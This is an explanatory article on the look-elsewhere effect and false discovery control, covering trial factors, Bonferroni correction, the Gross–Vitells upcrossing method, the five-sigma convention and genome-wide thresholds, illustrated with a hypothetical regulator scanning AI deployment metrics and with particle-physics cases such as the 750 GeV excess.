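# The Look-Elsewhere Effect and False Discovery Control When Many Outcomes Are Scanned for Anomalies

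## Why a wide search always turns up anomalies

The look-elsewhere effect is the increase in the chance of finding a striking fluke when a search covers many places. The name comes from particle physics, but the problem occurs wherever people search large datasets, including in clinical trials that compare many subgroups of patients, brain scans that compare many regions, and genetic studies that compare millions of DNA variants. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) treats all of these as the same error, which statisticians call selective inference, where the same data are used both to choose what to test and to test it. False discovery control is a family of methods that limit the share of flukes among a search's findings.

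Suppose a regulator monitors 2,000 AI deployments, each of which is one AI model at work in one setting, such as an insurance company's customer-service assistant. The regulator tracks 50 outcome measures for each deployment (complaints, refusals, transfers to a human agent and so on), which makes 100,000 pairs of deployment and measure, or cells. Once a month a program tests every cell for an unusually high value. In a month when nothing has gone wrong, a threshold that an ordinary cell crosses one time in twenty still produces about 5,000 false alarms. A three-sigma threshold produces about 135. Five sigma, the standard for a discovery in particle physics, produces about 0.03, or one false alarm in roughly three years. If the staff can look into 50 alarms a month, they would need a hundred months to check the false alarms that the first threshold produces in a single month.

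### What one test measures

One cell counts complaints about the insurer's assistant. If 2% of its conversations usually end in a complaint and it handles 10,000 conversations a month, the expected background is 200 complaints. The null hypothesis is that the count varies only by chance around this background. The typical size of this variation, the standard deviation, is 14 complaints, so a month with 190 or 211 is unremarkable.

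The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a month with 223 complaints it is about 0.05, because roughly one ordinary month in twenty has 223 or more. This p-value is one-sided because the regulator is interested only in high counts. A two-sided test would also count months with unusually few complaints, which would double the p-value.

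Sigma expresses a p-value as a number of standard deviations of a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the complaint counts follow such a curve, 242 complaints is a three-sigma result, with a one-sided p-value of 0.00135, and 270 is a five-sigma result, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Physicists quote sigma even for data that look nothing like a bell curve. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains that no actual standard deviation has to be involved, and that the conversion only gives a better feel for the size of a very small probability. By convention, physicists call a three-sigma result "evidence" and a five-sigma result a "discovery".

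The program raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a preset threshold, α. A false alarm is an alarm from a cell where the null hypothesis is true. A miss is a real effect that sets off no alarm. Sensitivity, which statisticians call power, is the probability that a real effect of a given size sets off an alarm. Suppose a software update raises the insurer's true complaint rate from 2% to 2.3%, which means 30 more unhappy customers a month. The 5% threshold catches the change in about two months out of three, and the three-sigma threshold catches it in about one out of five. A stricter threshold always leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

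### How the flukes add up

With one test, the chance of a false alarm under the null hypothesis is α and the chance of no false alarm is 1 − α. Now run m tests that are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others. The chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times, and the chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − α)^m

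At the 5% threshold, 20 tests give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and 100 tests give 99.4%.

| Threshold (one-sided) | 20 tests | 100 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | practically certain |
| Three sigma | 2.7% | 12.6% | practically certain |
| Five sigma | 0.0006% | 0.003% | 2.8% |

A three-sigma threshold that looks strict for twenty tests is useless for a hundred thousand. The most extreme cell in the regulator's table will exceed four sigma in about 96 ordinary months out of 100, so a monthly report that led with the worst cell would nearly always look alarming. Tommaso Dorigo, a physicist writing for the public on the website of CMS, a large experiment at the European laboratory CERN, explains that in a particle search, a bump that chance produces once in ten thousand tries at one fixed mass may appear once in a hundred tries somewhere in the whole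 range of masses. Physicists call the first probability the local p-value and the second the global p-value. The global p-value divided by the local one, here 100, is the trial factor, and calculating it for a real search takes some care.

The formula assumes independent tests, but the regulator's cells are related. Customers who complain also tend to ask for a human agent, so those two measures rise together on the same deployment. Cosma Shalizi's notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) show that under any kind of dependence, the chance of at least one false alarm lies between α, when all the tests amount to the same test, and m times α. The average is still 5,000 false alarms, because averages add up whether or not the tests are related. But dependence makes the monthly count vary well beyond the 4,850 to 5,150 that independent cells would produce in nearly every ordinary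 month. Some months bring far fewer false alarms and others far more, and a bad month can look like a real crisis.

Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, searched for links between star signs and emergency hospital admissions, where almost nobody expects a real effect. They randomly split the records of all 10.7 million adults in Ontario up to the age of 100 into two halves. In the first half, they took the most common causes of admission, found the star sign with the highest rate for each, and tested that sign against the other eleven. Of 223 diagnoses, 72 (32%) showed a significant excess at the 5% level. Picking the highest of twelve signs explains most of the gap between 32% and 5%. It amounts to running twelve tests, each with a 2.5% chance of an excess large enough to pass the two-sided test, so the chance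 that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%.

They then tested 24 of these links, two for each sign, in the second half of the population. Twenty-two disappeared, but Leos still had more gastrointestinal bleeding and Sagittarians more broken upper arms. Chance could explain even these two, since 24 tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level produce two or more significant results about one time in three.

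Austin and colleagues knew how many places they had searched, but often nobody knows, because the search is spread over many teams that each report one test. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, examined 341 papers that each link a single factor to a health condition in one public dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. About four such papers appeared each year until 2021, and 190 appeared in the first nine months or so of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers linked a factor, such as vitamin D or blood cadmium, to depression, and none corrected for the other 27 tests. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one search and applied a standard correction, 13 remained statistically significant.

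Even that count is probably generous to the papers. The survey now has over 700 variables, and 700 harmless variables would give about 35 "significant" links to depression by luck alone, so the 28 published successes may stand for a far larger number of attempts. Luck is a poor explanation for the strongest of them, though, because twelve had p-values below 0.001, where 700 harmless variables would produce fewer than one. Something else, such as poor general health behind both the factor and the depression, could still explain those links. In the statement introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, which is the information missing here. It calls p-values selected for being small "essentially uninterpretable".

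### Why a small p-value is not the chance of a fluke

Each of the regulator's 5,000 alarms in an ordinary month has a p-value of 0.05 or less, yet all of them are flukes, because nothing had gone wrong that month. The p-value is the probability of the data assuming that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call the common reading of a p-value as the probability that a result is a fluke "completely backwards".

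The mistake is very common. When two CERN experiments announced the Higgs boson at five sigma in 2012, the CMS team correctly said that the probability of the background alone fluctuating that far was about one in three million. The statistician David Spiegelhalter reviewed the press coverage in Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs* and found that nearly everyone except the BBC and, in part, the Wall Street Journal had reported this as the chance that the result was a fluke. Forbes reported it as the chance that the particle was not the Higgs boson, which is even further off. Experts do little better than journalists. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same confusion in every group. In one of those studies,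 only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks critics accuse people of misreading statistical tests too often. In *The probability that it be a statistical fluke* (2013), she blames the ambiguity of the title phrase. A charitable listener can take it to mean the probability that chance would produce such a bump, which is what a p-value is. The choice of reading made little practical difference for the Higgs boson, which most physicists expected to find, but it matters a great deal in a wide search.

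What the regulator wants to know is the share of alarms that are real, and this depends on how many real effects there are to find. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, works through a hypothetical case that happens to be the same size as the regulator's table. Geneticists test 100,000 DNA variants for a link with schizophrenia. Ten links are real, and the study has a 60% chance of catching each one at the 5% threshold. It therefore catches about six, along with about 5,000 of the variants that have nothing to do with the disease. Six out of 5,006 is 0.12%, so a positive result is real about 12 times in 10,000. In general, if R is the number of real effects for each null one,

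share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × R) / (sensitivity × R + α)

For a clinical trial of a drug with even odds of working, R is 1. With 80% sensitivity and the same 5% threshold, 94% of positive results are real. Ioannidis estimates about 85% after allowing for bias in how researchers run and report trials. So a result that just reaches p = 0.05 is believable in the trial but deserves almost no belief in the gene scan.

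Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, reject the claim in Ioannidis's title. They find his proof partly circular, because its model allows no study to supply more than modest evidence. In his formula, a positive result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by sensitivity divided by α, which can never exceed 20 at a 5% threshold, and a p-value of 0.04 counts the same as one of 0.00000004. Their objection to the title is fair, and it is also a reason to keep the actual p-value of an alarm. But they accept that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than the p-value, and the arithmetic of the gene scan still holds for anyone who uses a 5% threshold on a long list. Physicists also weigh prior belief, which Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, describes as "subconscious". For example,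 a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light needs far stronger data than a claim to have seen a process that established theory predicts.

### Two error rates and four positions

Whether a search controls its false alarms depends on what is counted. A family is the set of tests that the analyst corrects together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, with the share taken as zero when there are no alarms.

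Researchers disagree over whether to control the chance of any false alarm, the share of false leads, or neither. The most direct approach is to correct for every place searched, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays small. Particle physicists have traditionally set one very high bar, five sigma, for narrow and wide searches alike. In genetics and other fields that test thousands of hypotheses at once, many researchers accept a known share of false leads, often using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold from the whole list of p-values. Some epidemiologists and statisticians leave the thresholds uncorrected and either report every estimate with its uncertainty or pull the extreme estimates back towards the average.

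## Correcting for every place searched: trial factors

Choudalakis, in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*, uses an example to illustrate the main argument for reporting a global p-value. A physicist sorts the data into 10,000 bins, sees that one of them is far from the background prediction, and then designs a test that looks only at that bin. The p-value is tiny and correctly calculated, because simulated background data rarely deviate that far in that particular bin. But if a different bin had deviated, the physicist would have designed the test around that one. The local p-value assumes the bin was chosen in advance, whereas the global p-value accounts for the search over all 10,000.

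Local and global p-values can differ greatly. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of data that contained no signal. The largest bump had a local significance of 2.1 sigma, which a test at one fixed place would reach or exceed about once in 56 tries. The global p-value was 0.65, so about two out of three such searches would turn up a bump at least that large somewhere.

Global p-values also make searches comparable. If a hundred teams search where there is nothing to find, about one will report a global p-value of 1% or less, whether each team looked in ten places or ten million. To compare local p-values, a reader must find out how many places each team searched, and the teams may not have kept count.

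### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to keep the family-wise error rate at or below α across m tests is to raise an alarm only when a p-value is at or below α/m. For the regulator, with 100,000 cells and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm in a month, the threshold becomes 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 4.9 sigma. The insurer's assistant would need about 269 complaints in a month to trigger an alarm, compared with 223 at the uncorrected 5% threshold.

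The proof takes three lines. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of these produces a p-value at or below α/m with a probability of at most α/m, by the definition of a p-value. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts a month with two false alarms twice. Therefore

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

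The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the guarantee also covers correlated cells. By the same reasoning, the global p-value is at most m times the smallest local one. In *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016) work through an example with 50 independent tests at five sigma. The probability of at least one fluke that large is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so a five-sigma result in one test corresponds to 4.18 sigma for the whole search.

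When the tests are independent, the Bonferroni correction is barely stricter than necessary. With 100,000 independent cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%, just under the 5% that the regulator was willing to accept. The correction can be much too strict when the tests overlap. If a deployment's 50 outcome measures all recorded the same thing, the regulator would be running one test 50 times, and dividing the threshold by 50 would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%. Real effects would then have to clear a much higher bar than the 5% limit requires.

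### Searching for a particle at an unknown mass

Particle physicists run overlapping tests whenever they look for a particle of unknown mass. Some proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce a pair of photons. Physicists use the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass of a single particle that could have decayed into them. Ordinary processes produce pairs at every mass, with fewer at higher masses, so a chart of the number of pairs at each mass is a smooth falling curve. A new particle would add a bump at its mass, spread out because the detector measures energies imperfectly. Tests at two masses closer together than the bump's width use mostly the same photon pairs, so a fluke at one is nearly always a fluke at the other.

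Grosso and colleagues measured how much this overlap matters. They scanned simulated data at 350 evenly spaced masses, about seven for each width of a bump, so Bonferroni multiplies the local p-value by 350. They then generated 300,000 background-only datasets and counted how often a bump of about 3.2 sigma or more appeared anywhere. The true trial factor was about 50, so a bump of exactly that size has a global p-value of 4%, compared with 27% under Bonferroni. Testing 700 masses on the same data would double the Bonferroni p-value, although the extra tests would add almost no new chances for a fluke. Algeri and colleagues also object that the Bonferroni result depends on the number of grid points, which the analyst picks more or less arbitrarily.

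Simulation avoids the problem of overlap, because the simulated searches contain the same overlap as the real one. Physicists generate many datasets that contain only background, search each one exactly as they searched the real data, and record the most significant bump in each. The global p-value is the fraction of simulated datasets whose top bump is more significant than the real one. *Search for a narrow resonance with a mass between 10 and 70 GeV* (2026), by the CMS team, used this method with 500 simulated experiments. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. A proton weighs a little under one GeV.) The largest excess in the real data was at 13.6 GeV, with a local significance of 3.5 sigma. The global significance was 1.9 sigma, which corresponds to about 14 of the 500 simulated experiments having a larger excess.

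Five hundred simulations are enough to show that a bump is unimpressive, but physicists would need about ten million to establish a global significance of five sigma, because flukes that large appear only a few times in that many simulations.

### The method of Gross and Vitells

Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, replace most of this computing with a formula, using results that the statistician R. B. Davies had published in 1977 and 1987. Their method starts with a number that measures how bump-like the data look at each mass m. Physicists fit the data twice, once with background alone and once with a bump of adjustable height added at m, and calculate

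q(m) = −2 ln [ L / L(background plus best-fitting bump at m) ]

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. If there is no particle, q at any one fixed mass behaves like the square of a normally distributed number. The square root of q is the local significance in sigma, so q = 25 is a five-sigma bump.

Plotted along the mass range, q(m) forms a line of hills and valleys, and the candidate particle is the highest hill. The global p-value is the chance that background alone would push some part of the curve above the observed height, c. This can happen in only two ways. Either the curve is already above c at the left-hand edge of the range, or it crosses c from below at least once, which Gross and Vitells call an upcrossing. The chance of starting above c is just the local p-value. The chance of at least one upcrossing cannot be greater than the average number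 of upcrossings, U(c). So

global p-value ≤ local p-value + U(c)

This is close to Bonferroni's argument, but it counts hills instead of grid points. A finer grid draws the hills more smoothly but does not create new ones, so the arbitrary number of grid points drops out. At high levels, a second upcrossing in the same dataset is so rare that the two sides of the inequality are almost equal.

Counting upcrossings directly at c = 25 would again take millions of simulations, since nearly all of them would have none. Davies had worked out how the average falls as the level rises. For a search with one adjustable bump height, it is

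U(c) = U(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

So physicists can count upcrossings at a low level c₀, where a typical simulated dataset has several, and extrapolate to the level they care about. Gross and Vitells tried this on a toy search over masses from 0 to 120, with c₀ = 0.5, and found an average of 4.34 upcrossings per dataset across 100 simulated datasets. Extrapolating to c = 25 gives 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or about 2 upcrossings per 100,000 datasets. They checked the method against about a million simulated datasets and found excellent agreement for large bumps.

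For large bumps the calculation shortens to a single line:

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) · N · Z

Z is the local significance, and √(π/2) is about 1.25. N is the effective number of independent regions, meaning the number of separate stretches of the mass range where a fluke could independently occur. In the toy search N is 5.58, so the trial factor is 1 + 1.25 × 5.58 × 4, or about 29, at four sigma and about 36 at five sigma. A four-sigma local bump is then about 3.1 sigma globally, and a five-sigma bump is about 4.3. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a similar rule, that a typical search needs about four sigma locally to reach three sigma globally.

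The trial factor grows with Z even though the number of regions stays the same. The local p-value is the average share of the mass range where the curve lies above c. Each peak that reaches above c does so only over the width of its tip, which narrows as c rises. The share of the range above c therefore shrinks faster than the number of peaks that reach it, and the ratio of the global to the local p-value goes up. Physicists often approximate the factor by dividing the width of the search range by the width of a bump. Grosso and colleagues find that this is about right at three sigma but too low by a third at five.

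The method assumes a smooth curve along a continuous range. When the tested masses are further apart than the width of a bump, the tests are nearly independent and Bonferroni is accurate. Extrapolating from a low level can then overstate the trial factor, about twofold in an example from Grosso and colleagues. Algeri and colleagues also find cases where Bonferroni is less strict than this method, and they recommend a fixed sequence of steps for choosing between the two. The regulator's cells do not lie along a line, so there are no upcrossings to count, and the choice is between Bonferroni and simulation.

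A real effect can usually remain significant after correction for a trial factor of 100. When the ATLAS experiment at the LHC announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the signal had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV, and the trial factor of about 100 reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, about a third more data would have made up the difference.

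### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, in the first data from the LHC's higher-energy run. No accepted theory predicted a particle at that mass. According to Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016), the local significance was 3.6 sigma at ATLAS and 2.6 at CMS, and some physicists warned that a fluke somewhere in a range of about 2,000 GeV would be no surprise. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), however, combined the two results, put their global significance above three sigma, and called them "strong evidence for new physics". By the following August, theorists had written about 500 papers to explain the bump, according to Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016).

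The full analyses came out in June 2016. ATLAS, in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), searched for two kinds of particle and found local excesses of 3.9 and 3.8 sigma. Correcting for the search with simulated background data lowered both to 2.1 sigma globally. CMS, in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), added its 2012 data and found a local excess of 3.4 sigma. To get the global value, the team used the formulas of Gross and Vitells, but counted the crossings in the real data instead of in simulations. After a further correction for having tried several widths and two spins, the result was 1.6 sigma.

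| Excess | Local significance | Global significance | Trial factor (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, ATLAS, 2012 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
| 750 GeV, ATLAS, 2016 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 370 |
| 750 GeV, CMS, 2016 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 13.6 GeV, CMS, 2026 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 120 |

After the correction, the ATLAS bump went from a one-in-20,000 event to a one-in-56 event, and the CMS bump from one in 3,000 to one in 18. The ATLAS trial factor was so large partly because ATLAS did not know how wide the particle's bump would be, so it scanned over width as well as mass. Eilam Gross, the co-inventor of the method, went through the numbers in his slides *The Rise and Fall of the 750* (Gross, 2016). Scanning over mass alone, with about seven upcrossings at the lowest level, gives 2.7 sigma. Adding the width with a two-dimensional version of the formula gives 2.5 sigma, and the ATLAS value was 2.1 sigma.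 Gross described each of the three as "not something to write home about".

Cranmer (2015), a particle physicist writing two days after the December announcement, argued that a correction is still needed when two experiments see a bump in the same place. Many people felt otherwise, reasoning that if ATLAS shows where to look, CMS is testing a single mass and needs no correction. But this rule does not fix in advance which experiment picks the mass and which one tests it, or how close the two bumps have to be. Had CMS seen the larger bump, everyone would have used it to pick the mass for ATLAS. Cranmer proposes adding the two experiments' curves together at every mass, finding the highest peak of the combined curve, and correcting that once. If the experiments have equal sensitivity and resolution, the combined search has the same N as either search alone.

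This method counts the second experiment as evidence, though it gives it less weight than the pointer argument does. Combining 3.6 and 2.6 sigma as if both peaks were at exactly the same mass gives a local significance of about 4.4 sigma. With a trial factor like the one ATLAS found, the global significance is about 2.9 sigma, or one chance in 500, so the optimistic theory paper's arithmetic was not far off. But the combination overstates the evidence, because the ATLAS excess fitted best with a width of 45 GeV and the CMS excess with a very narrow particle. Gross also raised this objection, and pointed out that CMS had already searched the same place in its earlier data and seen nothing special.

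The pointer argument works when the place is fixed before anyone sees the new data, as it was for the LHC's 2016 run, which produced nearly four times as much data as 2015. The theorist Matthew Buckley told Physics Today that if the particle had been real, its significance would have risen above four sigma. CMS, in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), found no excess near 750 GeV. Its largest bump was now at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below one sigma. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reported no significant excess in ATLAS's 2016 data either. Reprocessing with better software had also reduced ATLAS's 2015 excess to 3.4 sigma, and no excess in the combined data from both years reached one sigma globally.

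The global values were a much better guide than the local ones, but one chance in 500 is still quite small for something that turned out to be a fluke. The trial factors covered only the photon-pair searches. The LHC experiments run hundreds of other searches, and a bump in any of them would have drawn the same attention. How many of those searches a correction should count depends on who defines "elsewhere". Physicists allow for the rest informally by requiring a local significance of five sigma, far more than the 750 GeV bump ever reached.

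### The genome-wide threshold

Geneticists apply the same reasoning in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at millions of positions and test each position for a difference. By convention, they accept a link when its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, slightly stricter than five sigma. This threshold comes from a Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by one million.

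The million is a rough estimate of the effective number of independent tests among common variants in people of European descent. A modern study may test many more variants than that, but variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so their tests overlap in the same way as tests at neighbouring masses. Geneticists therefore divide by a million however many variants a study includes. The figure corresponds to N in a mass search, except that the whole field uses the same value. The estimate depends on the population. People of African descent share shorter stretches of DNA, so their genomes contain more independent variation and require a stricter threshold.

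Findings that pass the threshold have mostly held up in new samples of people with similar ancestry, whereas results from earlier studies, which tested a few favoured genes at the 5% level, often could not be repeated. The gene scan that Ioannidis imagined shows why the stricter threshold helps. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 5 × 10⁻⁸ would cut the expected number of false alarms from about 5,000 to about 0.005. Even if only one of the ten real links passed, more than 99% of the positive results would be real, up from 0.12%.

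## One very high bar for all: the five-sigma standard

In the 1960s, particle physicists photographed collisions in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. They calculated the combined masses of the particles that came out, plotted these masses in histograms and looked for bumps. Many of the bumps they announced as new particles never appeared again. In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, Rosenfeld (1968) worked out how many such bumps chance alone would produce, and the five-sigma standard grew out of that count.

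### Rosenfeld's arithmetic

Laboratories around the world measured about two million collisions a year. A new particle could have decayed into any two, three or four of the particles that came out, so physicists could calculate about 17 masses from a typical collision, or about 35 million a year. A typical published histogram had 2,500 entries, so they were looking through about 15,000 histograms a year.

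Each histogram had about 40 bins, which left room for 40 different bumps one bin wide, 39 two bins wide and 38 three bins wide. Physicists also tried to enhance promising bumps by selecting part of the data, which created more opportunities for chance bumps. But most distrusted bumps only one bin wide and looked for other signs of a particle. Rosenfeld could not calculate the net effect of these habits, so he guessed that each histogram could produce between 10 and 100 deceptive bumps and used the lower figure.

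That makes 150,000 chances a year. An excess of four sigma or more comes up by chance about once in 32,000 tries, so four or five should have appeared every year, along with about 200 at three sigma. These estimates agreed reasonably well with the number of claims in the journals. At five sigma, there would be one fluke in about 23 years.

Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma before trying to explain a bump. Experimenters had a harder choice, because a group might have spent a year and a million dollars on its data. He told them to publish, but to regard any bump below about five sigma as "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". A repeat helps to separate real effects from flukes. If the data double, a real four-sigma bump should grow to about 5.7 sigma, while a fluke will on average shrink to about 2.8.

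His colleague Gerry Lynch made the same point with a computer program called GAME. When a friend brought him a four-sigma peak, Lynch drew a smooth curve through the data, as if the peak were a fluke, and had the program generate 100 random histograms from that curve. He hid the real histogram among them, and the two asked physicists in the corridors to pick the most surprising one. The physicists often picked a fake. Grosso and colleagues retell Luis Alvarez's account, from his Nobel lecture, of the program's first use, when the experimenter himself picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

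### From advice to convention

Physicists did not treat five sigma as a rule for another quarter of a century. Dorigo (2016), in *Extraordinary Claims*, a seminar on the history of the standard, points out that the bumps behind the J/psi particle in 1974 were so big that no one bothered to test them. The team that announced the W boson in 1983 had only six collisions and published no statistical analysis, though theory had predicted both the particle's mass and what its decay would look like.

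In 1976, physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, reported a new particle at about 6 GeV that turned out not to exist. They had allowed for the size of their search, calculating that chance would produce such a cluster of events somewhere in their mass range less than 2% of the time. Later that year they saw a three-sigma peak at 9.5 GeV. The earlier mistake had made them cautious, so they collected data for about six more months before announcing the upsilon. This particle was real, and by then its peak was far above five sigma.

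Dorigo calls the top quark the first particle that physicists discovered by deliberately applying the five-sigma criterion. In 1994, the CDF experiment at Fermilab had an excess of 2.7 sigma and a mass peak of more than three sigma at the mass that theory suggested, but claimed only "evidence". A year later, with about three times as much data, CDF and its rival DZero both reached five sigma and announced a discovery. The two experiments then applied the same bar to a rarer process, the production of single top quarks, and did not claim to have observed it until 2009. The LHC experiments also held back with the Higgs boson. Both had an excess of about three sigma at the same mass six months before they announced the discovery in July 2012. Lyons noted in 2013 that journals, too, were very reluctant to print the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for anything less than five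 sigma.

### Why so high

In *Five sigma revisited*, Lyons (2023) gives four reasons for the standard. One is that many three- and four-sigma effects, such as the 750 GeV excess, have disappeared when more data came in.

Another is systematic error, which does not average out with more data, such as error from a badly calibrated detector or a wrong estimate of the background. Physicists find it harder to estimate than random variation. If systematic errors dominate a measurement and are twice as large as the team thinks, an apparent five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. Lyons also passes on the physicist Bob Cousins's suggestion to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to reduce a result to five sigma, and then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

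The look-elsewhere effect is the third reason, and low prior plausibility is the fourth. If a bump at a fixed mass has a significance of Z sigma, the likelihoods in the last section imply that the data are at most e^(Z²/2) times as probable with a new particle as without one. This factor is about 90 at three sigma and about 270,000 at five. If physicists give a speculative particle odds of 1 to 10,000 before seeing any data, a three-sigma bump raises the odds to 1 to 110 at best, so the particle still probably does not exist. A five-sigma bump can raise them to 27 to 1.

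Physicists usually apply the five-sigma bar to the local p-value, which does not account for the look-elsewhere effect, even though that effect is one of the reasons for the bar. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to statistics and AI in physics, gives this as the current convention. Lyons explains that nobody can define "elsewhere" to everyone's satisfaction. A graduate student may count only the places searched in one analysis, while CERN's Director-General might count every analysis of CERN's data. The local five-sigma bar is meant to be high enough for any of these definitions.

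The margin that the five-sigma standard leaves depends on the size of the search. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) simulated searches through 28 mass distributions, one for each possible pairing of jets (sprays of particles), b-quark jets, photons, and electrons and muons of either charge. A local excess of five sigma in any of the 28 had a global significance of only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma. With 280 distributions, the global significance was about 1.5 sigma, which chance alone would produce in about one such search in 15. The paper treats the distributions as independent, which overstates the problem if flukes in different distributions tend to occur together. If the regulator's 100,000 cells are independent, a five-sigma alarm in one of them has a global significance of about 1.9 sigma.

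The choice between local and global significance mattered even for the Higgs boson. CMS reached 5.0 sigma locally, but *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2013) points out that this fell to 4.9 when CMS added further types of decay, as it had planned to do. *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice* (Staley, 2016) gives the global significance as 4.5 sigma for masses between 110 and 145 GeV. On a strict reading of the five-sigma standard, CMS had no discovery of its own, but hardly anyone took it that way, because ATLAS had found the same particle with a different detector and theory had predicted it.

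### Fourteen claims

In his 2013 note, Lyons suggested checking whether claims at five sigma turn out false less often than claims at four. Dorigo's seminar contains something like a first attempt, a list of 14 well-known claims, eight of them false, with the rounded significance and outcome of each.

| Claimed significance | Held up | Proved false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | Top quark (first evidence), Higgs boson (first evidence) | None |
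| 4 sigma | None | CDF's bump in pairs of b-quark jets with a photon, ALEPH's four-jet excess, CDF's bump in pairs of jets with a W boson, the 750 GeV excess |
| 5 sigma | Top quark, Higgs boson, single top quark, oscillations of the B<sub>s</sub> meson | None |
| 6 sigma | None | CDF's collision with two electrons and two photons, CDF's "superjets", the pentaquark seen at the HERA collider, faster-than-light neutrinos |

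Oddly, every claim at three and five sigma was right and every claim at four and six was wrong. Prior plausibility separated the true claims in this list from the false ones, but significance evidently did not. All six true claims concerned things predicted by the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, and none of the eight false claims did.

Four claims at six sigma have turned out to be false, so the five-sigma standard does not keep out every error. Chance was not the cause, since a six-sigma fluke occurs about once in a billion tries. The faster-than-light neutrino result, for example, came from a loose cable. Raising the bar to seven sigma would do little to prevent mistakes of that kind.

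The list cannot show how often five-sigma claims are wrong. Dorigo picked the cases by hand for a talk about anomalies, so he was more likely to include famous failures than routine successes. The top quark and the Higgs boson also appear twice each, so the six true claims cover only four phenomena. Answering Lyons's question would require collecting every claim above a given significance, including the routine ones, and following up each of them.

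### Lindley's question

O'Hagan recounts in *Higgs Boson* that a question from Dennis Lindley led him to write to a mailing list of Bayesian statisticians six days after the Higgs announcement. Bayesians start from the prior probability of a hypothesis and update it with data. From that point of view, he wrote, such an extreme standard makes sense only if the particle was very unlikely to exist or if a false announcement would have dire consequences, and neither seemed to be the case. He also asked whether anyone had told the physicists "what bad science" their methods were. O'Hagan later said that the provocative wording was his own, not Lindley's. His message drew more than 30 substantial replies.

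Several replies disputed that a false announcement would have been harmless. The search had taken some 45 years and billions of dollars, and the field could have lost its credibility and its funding after a retraction. Others pointed to the number of masses tested and to a 5.6-sigma pentaquark claim that its discoverers had to withdraw. Lyons was less defensive. In a reply reproduced in *more on statistical reasoning and higgs* (2012), he called the standard "an unfortunate tradition" that journal editors used more readily than physicists did. In the blog post *Is Particle Physics Bad Science?*, Deborah Mayo took the question to imply that if the Higgs boson was so plausible beforehand, a Bayesian analysis would have justified declaring it found long before the data reached five sigma, and she asked with some sarcasm why nobody had told the physicists.

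O'Hagan came to accept that the physicists had good reasons for caution, but he still called five sigma a "fudge". He thought they would gladly have announced the particle at 99.99% certainty if they had known how to calculate that certainty rigorously. Since they did not, in his view, they demanded an absurdly small p-value to cover everything the calculation left out. He conceded that a proper Bayesian analysis would be very hard, mainly because someone would have to put a probability on each thing that could have gone wrong.

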